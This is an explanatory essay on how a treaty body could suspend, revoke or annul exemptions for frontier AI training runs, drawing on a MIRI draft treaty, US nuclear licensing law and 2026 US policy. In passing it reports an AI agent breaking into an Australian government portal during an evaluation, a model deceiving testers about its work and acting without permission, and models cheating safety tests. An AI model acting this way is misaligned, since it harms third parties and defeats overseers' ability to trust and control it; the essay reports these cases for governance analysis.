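# Revoking a frontier AI training exemption before the run ends: grounds, procedure and wind-down

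## What a training exemption is and the ways it can end early

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a legal ban on training runs above a certain size, either for a set period or until governments agree that such training can safely go on. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An exemption is permission to carry out a run that the ban would otherwise forbid, and its holder is the developer or the state that answers for the developer. Under an international moratorium, a treaty body set up by the member states would grant exemptions and supervise the runs. It would normally attach conditions, such as a compute limit or a duty to report. A large run takes months, so the information behind an exemption can become outdated or prove false before the run ends. The treaty body then has to decide whether to stop a run it has allowed. No such moratorium is in force,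 so guidance on that decision has to come from treaty drafts, bills, the pauses that AI developers have imposed on themselves, and older licensing regimes.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, make a detailed case for a moratorium led by the United States and China that could last decades. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) before someone builds AI that far outstrips humans at every cognitive task. They acknowledge that a halt would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, burdening industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead.

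Exemptions could recover some of those lost benefits. A medical model may need a large run and pose little danger of escaping control, and safety researchers may need a fairly strong model to study. But every exemption leaves a big cluster of chips training lawfully, and inspectors must then tell permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder than checking that nobody is training at all. A treaty body can safely grant more exemptions if it can end them quickly.

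### How a run proceeds and what a pause costs

A run begins with pre-training, in which the developer's software feeds the model batches of data, usually text. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the data a little better. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards some outputs over others. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform.

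During training, the developer saves checkpoints. A full checkpoint contains the model's weights and the rest of the training state, such as the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data, so engineers can load it and resume from the same point. They can also test it, which makes checkpoints useful to an inspector. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt halt destroys no more than an hour of work. The main effects of a pause are therefore delay and idle hardware.

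Take an invented run on 40,000 chips, each of which sustains 4×10^14 operations a second for 100 days:

40,000 × 4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 1.4×10^26 FLOP

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $2.4 million a day and $240 million in total. Each hour of lost work costs $100,000, and a 30-day pause costs $72 million if the chips sit idle throughout. MIRI's proposal would leave existing AI systems in use, so the holder might reduce that loss by using the paused chips to serve older models, if it has permission. The chip price doesn't include other losses, such as staff leaving during a long pause or a rival pulling ahead if its own exemption is still in force.

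### Article IV of the MIRI draft

The website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, publishes a proposed treaty for such a moratorium. Article IV covers training. The proposal comes from a private organisation and is not law.

Under Article IV of the draft treaty, states ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and all post-training runs above 10^23. Developers may train below 10^22 without oversight. The state must report any other run between 10^22 and 10^24 to the treaty body (ISIA) before it starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of total FLOP, and the state must give inspectors supervised access to the data. The treaty body may refuse a run if that access is inadequate. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make to the training procedure mid-run, and is notified when the developer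 makes one.

If the treaty body does not respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval. It can extend the period by giving notice that it needs longer, and the draft sets no limit on the number of extensions. States may appeal against excessive delay. Under these terms, tacit approval protects an applicant if the body overlooks the application, but does little if the body is reluctant to approve it.

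Once the run starts, the state must hand over checkpoints on request. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty body may order a pause to that run or a whole class of runs until it considers further training safe.

The draft's closest equivalent to an exemption from the ban itself is a "carve-out". The treaty body may authorise carve-outs for specific activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council. A carve-out can permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the treaty body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the band below.

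The invented run would need a carve-out because it finishes at roughly 140 times the ceiling. It passes 10^22 FLOP in about ten minutes and 10^24 in about 17 hours. The pause power appears in the paragraph on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but a cluster of this size would complete any lawful run in that band within a day, before an inspector had done much with the first checkpoint. The power has some use on smaller clusters, since a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 of the same chips. On a cluster of this size, only runs under a carve-out last long enough for a pause to matter, and for those the text provides only for "oversight". A treaty body could argue that oversight includes the power to pause, or that "class of training runs" is wide enough to cover runs under a carve-out. A holder with $2.4 million a day at stake would argue the opposite, so a final treaty ought to settle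 the point.

MIRI's research paper describes the same scheme in slightly different terms. Scher and colleagues call 10^24 FLOP the Strict Threshold and 10^22 FLOP the Monitored Threshold, the same figures as the website. They summarize the thresholds more simply, writing that coalition authorities must approve and monitor runs between the two, and they don't mention approval by silence or the separate limit for post-training in that summary. They also name the United States and China as the first members of the Executive Council, while the website's Article IV mentions the Council without listing its members.

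Scher and colleagues favor a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, which is already above the limit. A developer that wanted to train an equivalent model from scratch would have to apply for an exemption.

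Article IV covers how a run gets permission in much more detail than how it loses it. Worrisome capabilities or behaviour are the only stated ground for a pause, and the Article does not define "worrisome". It gives the treaty body no express power to withdraw an approval, so it lists no grounds for revocation. Suppose the body discovers in the third week of a run that the developer submitted false training code. It can share information with the other states if it finds a violation, but its power to refuse a run for poor access to data applies only before the run starts.

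The holder has no right to a hearing before or after a pause. The Article allows only one appeal, against slow review, and only states can bring it, so a company would have to persuade its government to do so. A pause has no time limit and lasts until the treaty body is satisfied. After 100 idle days, the holder of the invented run would have lost another $240 million, as much as the planned cost of the whole run. The Article also has no provision for wind-down, the limited period in which a holder may take named steps to end an activity in an orderly way. It has no rules on who keeps the last checkpoint or whether anyone may continue testing it.

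Some of this looseness may be justified. If nobody can predict which capability will prove dangerous, a closed list of grounds would leave the treaty body unable to act on one the list omits. That argument supports a broad ground for a short halt, but it is much weaker support for an open-ended halt with no hearing, because the treaty body can examine the checkpoint while training is paused and should be able to give reasons within weeks.

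### Suspension, revocation, annulment, changed conditions and lapse

Suppose the treaty body intervenes in the hypothetical run on day 40, when the holder has spent $96 million and performed about 5.5×10^25 FLOP. What the holder loses depends on the legal form of the intervention.

A suspension halts the run but leaves the exemption in existence. The holder is still bound by the conditions on security and reporting, and when the suspension ends, the engineers load the last checkpoint and continue. The pause in Article IV is a suspension. Drafters need to consider whether a suspension also extends the exemption's expiry date. Suppose a run is suspended on day 40 for 40 days, with 60 days of training left, and the exemption expires on day 130. If the expiry date doesn't move, the holder restarts on day 80 with only 50 days of permission left.

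Revocation ends the exemption before its end date. If it comes on day 40, the first 40 days of training remain lawful, and the holder needs a new exemption to continue. A pause of a given length costs about the same on day 10 as on day 90, but revocation costs more the later it comes, because it leaves the holder with an unfinished run on which it has spent $24 million by day 10 and $216 million by day 90. The holder may still get some value from that money, because it keeps the lawfully trained checkpoint unless another rule takes it away. This also makes revocation alone a weak remedy when the danger lies in the model that already exists.

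Annulment cancels an exemption retroactively. The treaty body treats the exemption as never validly granted, typically because the applicant obtained it with false statements, so if it is annulled after 40 days, all 40 days of training count as forbidden. That strengthens the case for penalties and for taking the checkpoint away, and it removes the benefit of lying on the application. Annulment applies in fewer cases, though, because the defect must have existed when the treaty body granted the exemption. An alarming test result on day 40 that surprised everyone, including the holder, could justify suspension or revocation but not annulment.

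The treaty body might instead keep the exemption in force and change its conditions, for example by requiring weekly tests or lowering the compute limit. Such a change can still end the run early. If the treaty body cut the limit to 5.6×10^25 FLOP on day 40, the run would reach it in about twelve hours. A holder entitled to a hearing before revocation should also get one before a change that severe. Otherwise, the treaty body could avoid the hearing by calling a revocation a change of conditions.

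An exemption lapses without anyone's decision on its end date, or when the run reaches its authorised total of FLOP. An order against the holder can also lapse. For example, if a suspension expires after 14 days and the treaty body has not renewed it, training may resume. A rule on lapse therefore determines which side must act before time runs out. Under Article IV, a proposed run counts as approved if the treaty body does not respond within 30 days, but once the treaty body has ordered a pause, the chips stay idle until it acts.

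### The law in late 2026

No developer in the United States needs an exemption to train a model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

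Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This does not stop Congress, or an agency with other statutory authority, from creating a licence, so the National Law Review (2026) overstated the clause when it described it as an explicit prohibition on licensing. The legal forum Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit scheme without a statute anyway. Another clause says the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer with a grievance about the framework would need another legal basis for a claim.

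Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials approved the launch in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute, and urged Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events lends its argument some support. The control it describes applies to release, and developers could still train whatever they liked.

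The framework met its 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, still described it as unpublished on 13 October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the appearance of the label "de facto licensing" in both is not independent confirmation.

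Newer commitments do cover training. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it includes internal controls that monitor models during training and after release. The Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the approach but objected that it leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. According to CNA, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

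Binding rules are further along in the states. Tam's survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United States*, lists a Californian act in force since January 2026, under which large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a New York act that takes effect in January 2027. Tam describes duties of disclosure, reporting and audit, but no permits to train. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, and the FRONTIER Act is among the recent proposals on frontier models. None of these bills has become law.

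## Misreporting and broken conditions as grounds for revocation

Because no developer yet needs permission to train, the most useful law on losing a permission through misconduct comes from older licensed industries, and nuclear power has an especially full record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials in the United States. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which is part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, it may revoke a licence on any of four grounds:

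- a material false statement in the application, or in a statement of fact that the NRC required;
- conditions, revealed by any means, that would have justified refusing the licence at the start;
- failure to build or operate the facility as the licence and the application specify;
- breach of the Act or of any NRC regulation.

The Commission "may" revoke on these grounds but does not have to, so it can choose a milder response. The Act applies to reactors, so it is only an analogy for training runs. The analogy holds fairly well, because a treaty body would also have to approve something complicated largely on the applicant's own description, and its inspectors could check only part of it.

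### When a false statement is material

Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company gave federal regulators false information about its site at North Anna, where it wanted to build four reactors near a geological fault. A licensing board fined it $60,000 over 12 false statements, and *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) called the board's penalties the most severe in its 13-year history. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reduced the count to seven statements and the fine to $32,500, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Fourth Circuit, 1978).

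The Commission treated information as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing the job. This test is broader than asking whether the truth would have changed the decision, and the difference mattered at North Anna. In a related case, an NRC appeal board ruled that the site was stable and that the fault did not rule out the construction permits, so the truth would probably have led to the same permits. The statements were still material, because staff assessing the ground under a reactor needed to know about a fault in it.

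A treaty body could use the broad test to decide whether the holder has misreported, and the narrow test to decide what to do about it. For example, an applicant might list five sources of training data and omit a sixth, a large collection of virology papers. Inspectors would certainly have looked at the sixth source, so the omission is material. If they would have approved the run with those papers filtered out, the treaty body can now order the filtering. If they would have refused the run, the treaty body should end the exemption.

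The Commission also treated omissions as misreporting at North Anna. The company failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at its permit hearings and did not hand over reports by its own geology consultants. The Commission reasoned that no set of regulations can list every fact that might matter, so an applicant has to volunteer important ones.

### Whether the holder must have meant it

Everyone in the North Anna case agreed that the company believed its statements when it made them. The Commission held it liable anyway, and the Fourth Circuit accepted the Commission's reading of section 186. The company's honesty did affect the penalty. When an environmental group complained that $32,500 was far too low, the court answered that the sum was reasonable because the company had not intended to deceive. The Commission also cleared the company on two charges about a consultant's opinion,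 because he sincerely held it and had investigated with proper care.

The NRC later separated honest errors from lies more clearly. The Commission approved a rule that information from licensees must be "complete and accurate in all material respects" (Chilk, 1987, *Staff Requirements*). An innocent error breaks that rule and can still support revocation. But the Commission reserved the label "material false statement" for egregious cases with some element of intent, since most people hear it as an accusation of lying.

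The enforcement policy that came with the rule graded misreporting by the holder's state of mind and by how the NRC would probably have responded to correct information. A wilful failure, or one about very significant information, fell in the top two severity levels. An error reached the second level if a responsible official showed careless disregard for accuracy, or if correct information would probably have led the NRC to take a different position, even if the mistake was honest. It reached the third if correct information would probably have prompted an extra inspection or a similar inquiry.

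Liability without intent suits a training run because the run lasts only 100 days. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the training logs in a few days, whereas proving what an executive knew can take months. However, nervous holders may report everything. Commenters warned the NRC that cautious licensees would flood it with information, and the Commission replied that the duty to volunteer information covered only what the licensee itself had recognised as significant. That limit would be risky for AI because a holder could avoid the duty by not looking closely at its own results. A list of reportable events, such as a security breach or a change of training data, would make the duty harder to avoid.

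The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would set a softer standard for the public reports that developers issue when they release a model. It would forbid knowingly inaccurate statements in those reports but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That standard is sensible for a public report, but an application for an exemption is different because the treaty body relies on it to decide whether an otherwise illegal activity may begin.

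### Annulment, revocation or correction

Section 186 makes no separate provision for annulment. A treaty could reserve it for an applicant that knowingly made a false statement before the grant, where the truth would have led to refusal. If the false statement was an honest mistake but the truth would still have led to refusal, revocation is fairer because it stops the run without making weeks of good-faith training retroactively illegal. If the treaty body would have granted the exemption anyway, an honest holder should have to correct the record and perhaps accept a new condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification and revocation of licenses* (2010) allowed for such partial remedies in American nuclear regulation, letting the NRC revoke, suspend or modify certain materials licences "in whole or in part" over a material false statement.

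Deliberate lies about something that would not have changed the decision are harder to classify, but revocation is enough for most of them and a fine is enough for the smallest. The Commission argued in 1987 that it would never have licensed anyone who was not committed to giving it complete and accurate information. On that reasoning, every deliberate lie would justify annulment, because the Commission would have refused the license had it known of the lie. The argument is strong where inspectors depend on the holder's records for most of what they know, but taken literally it would annul an exemption because a manager backdated a training certificate.

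Annulment is also the wrong remedy for anything the holder does after the grant, including an undeclared change to the training procedure. A holder that makes a small pre-approved change, such as lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and forgets to give the notice that MIRI's draft requires is only late with a report. If a holder with an exemption for a medical model instead adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for breaking into simulated computer networks, it is doing training that nobody approved. This corresponds to the third ground in section 186, operating outside the terms of the licence, and revocation would be reasonable even if the original application was entirely true.

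### Late reports and the Medicare portal

An accurate report can still arrive too late to be much use, as happened in Australia in 2026. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

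Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the intrusion. OpenAI took about 55 days to record the incident and 29 more to tell the agency. It attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay, because OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, set a useful standard: reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place. He thought OpenAI's report did not meet it, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC.

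The government caused some of the later delay. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident. A treaty body that sets tight deadlines for holders therefore needs a named contact who is always on duty.

OpenAI held no exemption, and Australian government sources thought it unlikely that the company had broken the law, so the case is more useful for testing possible reporting rules than as an example of a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the portal breach qualified and OpenAI knew enough on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August and arrived 26 days late. The need to investigate would have been a weak excuse, because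 the bill lets a developer amend its report later. OpenAI could have sent a short notice at once and added details as it confirmed them.

The 72-hour rule would not have shortened the first 55 days, because the clock starts only when the developer learns the facts. An exemption would also need a deadline for examining the logs, perhaps every week. In the invented run from the previous section, an incident on day 10 that was reported 84 days later would reach the treaty body on day 94, when the holder had spent about $226 million of its $240 million.

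Revocation would be too harsh for a first offence by a holder that behaved as OpenAI did. OpenAI found the breach itself and reported it before the government knew, and its email disclosed that the agent had created a test file on the server. A formal warning and a new schedule for reviewing logs would be appropriate, along with a suspension if the containment weakness was still open. Proof that someone had deliberately delayed the report would change this assessment, as would a second similar delay.

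### Sorting breaches of conditions

An exemption for a large run would probably carry conditions on at least total compute, security of the weights, containment (keeping the model from reaching outside systems during training and tests), inspectors' access to the data, and delivery of checkpoints. A breach is much more serious if the holder can no longer undo it.

A holder that overruns its compute limit can return to the last checkpoint before the overrun and delete the later ones, if inspectors can confirm the deletion. It can repair a weak password system, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied. Engineers can close a gap in an isolated test network, though that won't reverse what the model did outside it. Handing over a checkpoint late causes little harm if the file still exists, but if the holder has overwritten it, inspectors can never examine the model as it was that day.

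A breach of the data access or checkpoint delivery conditions should carry more weight than its immediate harm suggests, because it can hide other breaches. The NRC treats violations that impair its oversight in a similar way. In a vote sheet, one NRC commissioner supported continuing to treat violations separately if they are wilful, weaken oversight or have actual or potential consequences, arguing that they go to the core of the agency's mission.

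The agency describes its general approach in its Enforcement Policy, a statement of practice that it may depart from. Under the August 2025 edition (NRC, 2025), it weighs a violation's consequences, risk and duration. It may let a plant keep operating despite a breach that poses little risk. It may order a shutdown if the breach itself leaves the public without adequate protection, or if the failure behind it casts doubt on the licensee's ability to provide that protection. A revision took effect in February 2026. The changes listed in the notice (NRC, 2026) include new examples of severity but do not alter these principles.

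Revocation is the far end of the scale. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes notices of violation and civil penalties as the agency's main tools, with orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence also available. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, a category that also covers individuals and companies without licences. A similar scale for training exemptions might look like this:

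| Breach | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, isolated and already cured | A checkpoint arrives six hours late | Written warning |
| Significant but curable, with no intent | A staffing error keeps inspectors from the data for a week | Order to correct by a deadline, closer reporting, possibly a fine |
| Dangerous, careless or repeated | The model reaches an outside network through a gap the holder knew about | Suspension until inspectors verify the repair |
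| Deliberate concealment, or serious harm the holder cannot undo | The holder keeps a second, false set of training logs | Revocation |

Repetition should move a breach down the table, since one late checkpoint may be an accident, but six in a row suggest that the holder either can't or doesn't want to comply. The treaty would have to define its terms for repeated breaches. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the NRC's revised policy defines "isolated", "repetitive" and "programmatic" violations more clearly, for consistency. In most of these cases the holder should also have a chance to correct the breach before it loses the exemption, and a later section covers that procedure.

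### The FRONTIER Act's list for auditors

The FRONTIER Act lists grounds for revoking auditors' licences. The bill would not license training runs, but it would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. An Under Secretary of Commerce would write the licensing rules, including a list of findings that require revocation. The bill specifies six of these findings, and four would adapt well to training exemptions.

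The first finding is that the auditor's plan is "materially misleading or inaccurate". An applicant for a training exemption also submits a plan, consisting of its training code and compute estimate, so a treaty could use this wording almost unchanged. Another finding is that the auditor has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. For a training run, the equivalent would be a departure that materially increases the danger or weakens supervision. This would cover the added hacking stage but not the forgotten notice about the learning rate.

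The bill also requires revocation if a material change compromises the auditor's independence from the AI industry. A developer has no such independence to lose, but its exemption may depend on someone else's, for example that of an outside laboratory that tests the checkpoints. If the holder bought that laboratory, the treaty body would lose a safeguard it relied on. Replacing the laboratory would restore the safeguard, so a deadline for doing so makes more sense than immediate revocation.

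A finding that advances in technology have made the auditor's methods obsolete involves no misconduct. A training plan can become obsolete in the same way, for example if researchers show halfway through the run that models can reliably cheat on the safety test the plan relies on. The treaty body would then have good reason to suspend training until the holder had a better test, and to revoke the exemption only if none was available. The next section covers cases where the model itself behaves dangerously without any breach.

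The bill's other two findings show the advantages and risks of making revocation compulsory. Under the first, an auditor must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled. It has a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's failure to act was to blame. This defence rewards auditors for raising problems early. Under the second, an auditor must lose its licence if it has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5, even if the failure is immaterial. Those obligations include filing some reports within seven days, so on a literal reading, an auditor that filed one of them a day late would have to lose its licence.

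Compulsory revocation makes the consequence of a breach predictable and protects officials from pressure to spare a powerful company. A treaty body supervising the world's richest firms would face a lot of this pressure. But the more drastic the compulsory remedy, the more tempted officials will be to avoid making the finding that triggers it. A treaty could make revocation compulsory for deliberate falsification of training records and leave it discretionary for other breaches.

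### Leniency for holders that report themselves

Harsh penalties for misreporting can lead to less reporting. The NRC considered this problem when it narrowed its use of the term "material false statement". A few commenters argued that the threat of such an ugly label gave licensees more reason to report fully and on time. According to Chilk, the Commission thought fear of the label could stop people from coming forward. Most commenters supported the change. Both sides were predicting how companies would react to a label. Revoking a training exemption puts far more at stake, so its effect on disclosure is easier to estimate.

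Suppose the holder of the invented run discovers on day 60 that it has broken a condition, and nobody else knows. It has spent $144 million. If it reports the breach and loses the exemption, assume that it loses all of that money. If it hides the breach and inspectors find out, it loses the $144 million and pays a fine as well. At $1 million a day, the top rate for many violations in the FRONTIER Act, the fine for the remaining 40 days would be $40 million. A holder that cares only about money will hide the breach unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 78 percent:

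144 / (144 + 40) ≈ 0.78

If reporting leads only to a ten-day pause, which costs $24 million, the threshold falls to 13 percent:

24 / (144 + 40) ≈ 0.13

The calculation leaves out the holder's spending after day 60 and the profit it hopes to make from the finished model. Still, it shows that leniency can greatly increase disclosure when inspectors are unlikely to discover a breach themselves. It also shows that a fine of $1 million a day has little effect on a run that costs $2.4 million a day, where even a short pause costs more than the fine for the same number of days.

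The NRC already lets licensees reduce a civil penalty by finding the violation themselves and correcting it promptly and thoroughly. Morgan Lewis reports that the agency's revised policy clarifies how. Under the 1987 policy, the agency would generally take no action over inaccurate information if the licensee corrected it promptly, before the agency relied on it or raised a question. Otherwise the NRC considered how easy the error was to detect, how quickly it was corrected and who found it.

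The condition that a correction must come before the treaty body relies on the application would need changing for a training run. The body relies on the application from the moment it grants the exemption, so almost every correction during the run would come too late. A better cut-off would be a fixed number of days after the holder discovers the error, perhaps a few, and before inspectors ask about it. Without the fixed number of days, a holder could withhold a correction until it heard that an inspection was coming.

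Leniency for prompt disclosure should reduce the punishment without limiting the treaty body's power to make the run safe. If a holder promptly reports that its model has escaped containment, training still has to stop, but the holder should be able to resume once it has repaired the fault, without a fine or a mark against its next application. A holder that confesses on day 60 to lying in its application might avoid the fine but should still lose the exemption. Otherwise, applicants could lie to get started and confess once the run was under way.

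### An honest forecast and a concealed one

The holder of the hypothetical run declared 1.4×10^26 FLOP. Suppose the treaty body made that figure the compute limit, and the run is now heading for 1.6×10^26. At the same speed, the run would reach the limit around day 101 and finish around day 116, at an extra cost of about $35 million. The excess of 2×10^25 FLOP is only 14 percent of the declared total, but it is 20 times the ceiling for an entire run under MIRI's draft.

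In the honest version, the holder based its estimate on smaller training runs. On day 60 its engineers notice that the model is improving more slowly than those runs predicted, and they tell the treaty body within 72 hours. The original estimate resembles the consultant's opinion at North Anna, because the holder sincerely believed it and had done the work to support it. The run has used only 8.3×10^25 FLOP of its 1.4×10^26 limit, so no breach has occurred. The treaty body has more than five weeks to test the latest checkpoint and decide whether to raise the limit. If it refuses, the holder stops at the existing limit and keeps what it has trained.

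Now suppose that a planning document from before the application already forecast 1.6×10^26. The applicant knowingly declared a false, lower figure to avoid the outside security review required for any run above 1.5×10^26. The true figure might not have led to refusal, because the applicant might have passed the review. A fair rule would make the applicant prove that it would have passed, since its lie created the doubt. If it can't, the treaty body should annul the exemption, which would make all 60 days of training unlawful.

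A holder may also give an honest first estimate and lie later. The engineers see the new forecast on day 60, and a manager tells them to keep reporting the old one. The treaty body could revoke the exemption as soon as it found out, even before the run crossed the limit, and fine the holder for each false report since day 60. Annulment doesn't fit because the application was truthful when the holder made it, so the first 60 days would remain lawful.

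These three runs look identical on the compute meter until day 101. To tell them apart, inspectors need the holder's reliably dated internal forecasts, so the exemption should require the holder to keep every forecast from the planning stage onward and produce them on request.

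## Worrying evaluation results during the run

An exemption holder can report honestly, meet every condition, and still find during the run that its model is more dangerous than anyone expected. The treaty body has to decide which test results count as "worrisome", how sure it must be before it acts on one, and whether a bad result can end the exemption or only suspend it, if it is to use a pause power like the one in MIRI's draft fairly.

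### How a checkpoint test becomes a trigger

Inspectors can test a copy of a checkpoint while the run continues. Suppose they worry that the model could break into computer systems. Before training starts, the treaty body and the holder agree on 200 hacking tasks and a threshold of, say, 71 solved tasks. Every few days, the inspectors load the newest checkpoint and try to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation. A model halfway through pre-training mostly continues text and may ignore instructions, so they might train it briefly on worked examples, then give it hacking tools and several attempts at each task. If it solves at least 71 tasks, they check for mistakes, such as an answer left visible in a task file, and repeat the test with new tasks. The treaty body then decides what to do about the run.

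The threshold for a worrying result has to be set before the result is known. After a surprising score, a holder with millions of dollars at stake has reason to call the test flawed, while a nervous official may see danger in an ordinary score. Developers already accept this principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies provide for tests during training, efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities, and conditions for halting development. But a developer can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, and dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A threshold written into an exemption would bind the holder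 until the treaty body changed it.

OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2026 with a model named Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

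On 7 August, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, according to a news report on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls and kept testing. Experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the warning.

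A complete halt of that length would cost the exemption holder in the hypothetical run $60 million. OpenAI avoided one by continuing some of Astra's training in its most secure environments and stopping the work that did not yet meet the new standard. A treaty body could take a similar approach, requiring tighter containment when it cannot rule out a danger and suspending the run if a second test confirms it.

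### Capability, behaviour and unexpected speed

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it. A behaviour test looks for harmful things it does without being asked, such as lying about its work or entering a system outside its task. A model's results on the two can differ. Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also behaved better in OpenAI's tests. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on behaviour, and OpenAI cancelled the release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking for permission.

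Dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour also call for different remedies. A holder can rarely remove a dangerous capability without losing something useful, because the skill that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so it usually has to guard the model better. Bad behaviour may have a cause that engineers can fix, such as an automated grader that rewarded cheating. They can go back to a checkpoint from before the problem, repair the grader and train again. OpenAI chose a similar course with GPT-6.1 Astra, since it hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model.

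The model can also improve faster than forecast while it is still harmless. If the holder predicted that the model would solve 30 percent of the tasks on day 50 and it solves 50 percent, it may pose no danger that day. But the treaty body approved the security measures based on that forecast, which is probably wrong about day 100 too.

### Salvador's forecasts with tolerance ranges

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American approval scheme that relies heavily on such forecasts. Salvador based it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It would cover runs above 10^26 FLOP, so the invented run would qualify. The developer would apply to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration for authorisation to train. In the application, it would predict the model's scores at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each score, and support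 the predictions with evidence such as scaling laws, which are equations relating a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The regulator would then set the security level to match the predicted capabilities, with some margin.

If a score fell outside its predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. Salvador accepts that the developer may be unable to explain the surprise. The developer could regain the regulator's confidence if its new predictions came true, or if it could argue that the emerging abilities were not worrying. If the new forecast ended much higher than the old one, the developer would have to strengthen its protections.

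In extreme cases, a board of officials and independent experts could force a pause. Salvador's example is a model that already matches the state of the art a third of the way through training and is likely to improve substantially. In the hypothetical run, that point would come around day 33, after $80 million had been spent. The board could also pause a run if, given the revised forecast, it would probably not be authorised under current circumstances.

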